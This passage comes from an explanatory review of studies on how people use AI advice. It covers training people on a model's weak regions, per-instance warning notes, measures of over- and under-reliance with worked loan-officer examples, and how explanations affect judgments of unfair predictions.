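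On-screen recommendations did not help people who had been trained. Their accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with training alone, and they took longer. They also pressed "Use AI" on two-thirds of the photographs, and their accuracy was close to the AI's own. They may have let the recommendations replace what they had learned, but oddly, people who saw recommendations without training pressed the button only a fifth of the time. Accuracy in that untrained group was 4.2 points higher than with only the AI on the screen, but the corrected p-value was 0.21, so the recommendations may have helped a little or not at all.

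The experiment by Mozannar and colleagues is decent evidence that training helps people, but weak evidence that IntegrAI's regions are the reason. They argue that trained people did not improve just through practice, because training on Domino's regions produced no significant gain. That doesn't rule out practice, since the two kinds of training differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which could easily be chance. The Domino group also received no descriptions of the regions, so even a clear difference wouldn't show whether better regions or better explanations had caused it.

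People's written comments afterwards are consistent with their having learned something about the regions. According to a GPT-4 summary, trained people more often mentioned outside cues such as the type of road and whether there were cars, while untrained people mostly relied on what they could see themselves unless the picture was too blurry.

### No gain on exam questions

The same training did not help people answering multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, which gave its answer and a one-sentence explanation. Each group again had 50 people, this time with 15 questions per condition, and the training covered seven regions.

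| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 72.9% |
| AI, no training | 75.0% |
| AI after training | 74.4% |
| AI with recommendations after training | 73.7% |
| AI with recommendations, no training | 69.8% |

Recommendations without training may even have done harm. People given them were 5.2 points less accurate than with the AI and no recommendations, and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the effect weakly significant, but the corrected p-value is 0.10, so it could be due to chance.

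The paper gives two possible reasons why training didn't help. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so there were few questions on which someone should overrule it. People also already had some warning from GPT-3.5's explanations of its answers. According to one explanation, it was unclear which president the question meant, which is a good reason to doubt the answer.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* adds that the training may have worked without improving measured accuracy. A person can learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at a subject and still get a question wrong because they are bad at the subject too. The researchers therefore taught 20 people the descriptions from the earlier experiment. Before and after, they asked only whether each person would use the AI on each of 20 questions.

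Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for those who had it. But no comparison group answered the questions twice without teaching, so some of the improvement might have come from seeing the same questions again. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after a pilot in which most crowdworkers had misunderstood the task or made little effort.

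The average also hides some large losses:

| Questions | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Matching none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |

People seem to have applied some descriptions to questions those descriptions didn't cover, which would explain the drops. The last row is harder to interpret. People couldn't have learned about those questions directly from the descriptions, but they may have taken the absence of a warning to mean they could use the AI.

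### A sentence beside the prediction

A warning can also be shown only on the instances it applies to. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The study recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI, and 25 had the AI and the notes.

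The researchers used a mock-up AI so that they could choose where it failed. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five from one weak group and one of five from the other. Among the birds, for example, one weak group was two kinds of wren and the other was two kinds of woodpecker. The notes appeared on all ten cases from the weak groups and were always accurate, which a real slice discovery method could not guarantee.

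People with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. They did not do significantly better overall than people with the AI alone in any of the three tasks. The notes helped most clearly on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone. Adding the notes eliminated that drop.

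On the fake reviews, the notes did not improve accuracy in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right on 20% of such reviews, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Participants apparently didn't infer this, and a note saying "the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better than a percentage. The bird task had ten kinds to choose from, so rejecting the AI's answer still leaves nine, and a warning helps only someone who can recognise the bird.

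Cabrera and colleagues also noticed that people relied on the AI more for the ordinary cases when the weak ones carried notes. This would be useful to a lender, who wants officers to trust sound predictions as well as doubt bad ones. However, the difference between the AI with notes and without them was not significant on those cases, so the result is only suggestive. The experiment also couldn't show the risk of this extra trust, because the notes covered every group on which the mock AI was weak. A real list of regions is always incomplete, and more trust in the unmarked cases would make the missing regions more harmful.

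### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers call following wrong AI advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. A person's accuracy alone doesn't show which mistake they are making. Suppose an AI gives correct advice on 80 of 100 loan applications. One officer always follows it, while another rejects 16 of the 80 correct recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both officers decide 80 applications correctly, but all 20 of the first officer's mistakes come from over-reliance, while 16 of the second officer's 20 come from under-reliance.

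| | Officer who always follows | Officer who second-guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Both officers are right 80% of the time, but they need opposite training. Warnings could help the officer who always follows the AI. The other already catches most of the AI's errors and would gain more from learning where it is dependable.

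Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured such behaviour. Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 of them. Ten used a newer pair of measures, which require people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

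relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

The first answers show whether the AI misled someone or merely agreed with them. Suppose a third officer judges the same 100 applications alone before seeing the advice, and changes an answer only if the AI disagrees:

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 60, keeps all | 12, keeps 9 |
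| Officer wrong at first | 20, corrects 10 | 8, keeps all |

Relative AI reliance is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The officer accepts wrong advice in 11 of 20 cases, an over-reliance of 55%. In eight of those cases the officer had already made the same mistake, and in the other three the AI misled the officer. A warning that just stopped the officer from switching to the AI's wrong answer would prevent three errors. It would prevent the other eight only if it made the officer reconsider an answer that the AI had confirmed.

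Committing to an answer before seeing advice may change how people treat that advice, and few workplaces would ask for every decision twice. These measures therefore suit experiments better than everyday monitoring.

The share of cases in which people press "Use AI" is less informative, because it doesn't separate good advice from bad. In the traffic light experiment, training raised this share from 16.5% to 25.5%. That could mean less under-reliance, more over-reliance or some of both, although the rise in accuracy makes a harmful mixture unlikely. People who agree with the AI can also enter the same answer themselves instead of pressing the button.

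Asking people how much they trust the AI is no substitute for observing what they do. Raees and Papangelis note that someone can trust a system highly because it agrees with them. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, the notes changed how people handled the woodpeckers but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

All these measures treat advice as either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that *overreliance* is harder to define for a chatbot, because its output is conversational and complex and people use it for many purposes. If a chatbot summarizes a loan application in ten statements, two of them false, an officer who accepts the whole summary is right to accept eight statements and wrong to accept two. To measure overreliance, a researcher would have to check which statements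 affected the officer's decision.

### Which explanations expose an unfair prediction

People reviewing a fairness flag may also disagree about what is unfair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person rated six predictions, two of which the original model would have reversed if the defendant's race had been different.

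Some participants saw a general explanation, which either listed how much each fact counted in the model or gave the reoffending rates of past defendants by age, race and so on. Others saw an explanation of the individual prediction, which either named the changes that would have reversed it, including a change of race, or gave the number of past defendants with identical records who had reoffended.

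Participants rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others, and individual explanations made the difference clearer than general ones did. This makes sense because a list of weights shows that race matters somewhat in the model, but not whether it changed the prediction for a particular defendant. General explanations could even reassure people who already favoured using machine learning for such decisions, as they gave higher fairness ratings when they saw one.

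Telling participants that a different race would have reversed the prediction had the strongest effect, but only on those who thought it wrong to use race at all. A third of the participants thought using race was fair or were neutral. Two reviewers could therefore understand the same flag equally well and reach opposite conclusions. A lender or court that uses such flags would have to tell reviewers what it counts as unfair.

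The evidence for that pattern is not strong. Dodge and colleagues expected the statement about race to stand out most with the more biased of two models, but found no significant sign of this until they added people's views on race to the analysis. The race-dependent predictions were also all close calls, with an average confidence of only 52% in the original model. People who saw the records of identical defendants may have reacted to the near-even split rather than to race. One objected that the model had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom barely half reoffended. Reviewers may well react the same way to IFAC's interface, which shows even fewer similar people.

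### Mostly lay people, and older models

Little of this evidence comes from people who make such decisions for a living. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. The studies of slices and region training described above relied on students, crowdworkers and friends of the researchers. Loan officers might do better, since they have real knowledge to rely on when warned to ignore the model, but they might also be more set in their habits.

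Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians, but the clinicians did not learn any regions. Verheyden and colleagues asked human resources employees only to understand a fairness dashboard, not to make decisions with it. Neither study shows whether a doctor or recruiter who has learned a model's weak regions makes better decisions a month later.

Both language model experiments also used answers from GPT-3.5, and current models get far more of those exam questions right. If Mozannar and colleagues are right that training failed because the AI was so much better than the people, training would probably help even less on the same questions today. It has a better chance of helping on tasks where people still know things the model doesn't.

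The most important experiment for fairness flags would give reviewers real flagged cases and compare their decisions with and without the reasons for the flags. No one has yet run this experiment for IFAC. Lenders and colleagues suggest that experts could help choose which groups to examine and how to measure similarity between people. A user study should also show reviewers explanations for the predictions that IFAC does not flag, so that they can question those too.
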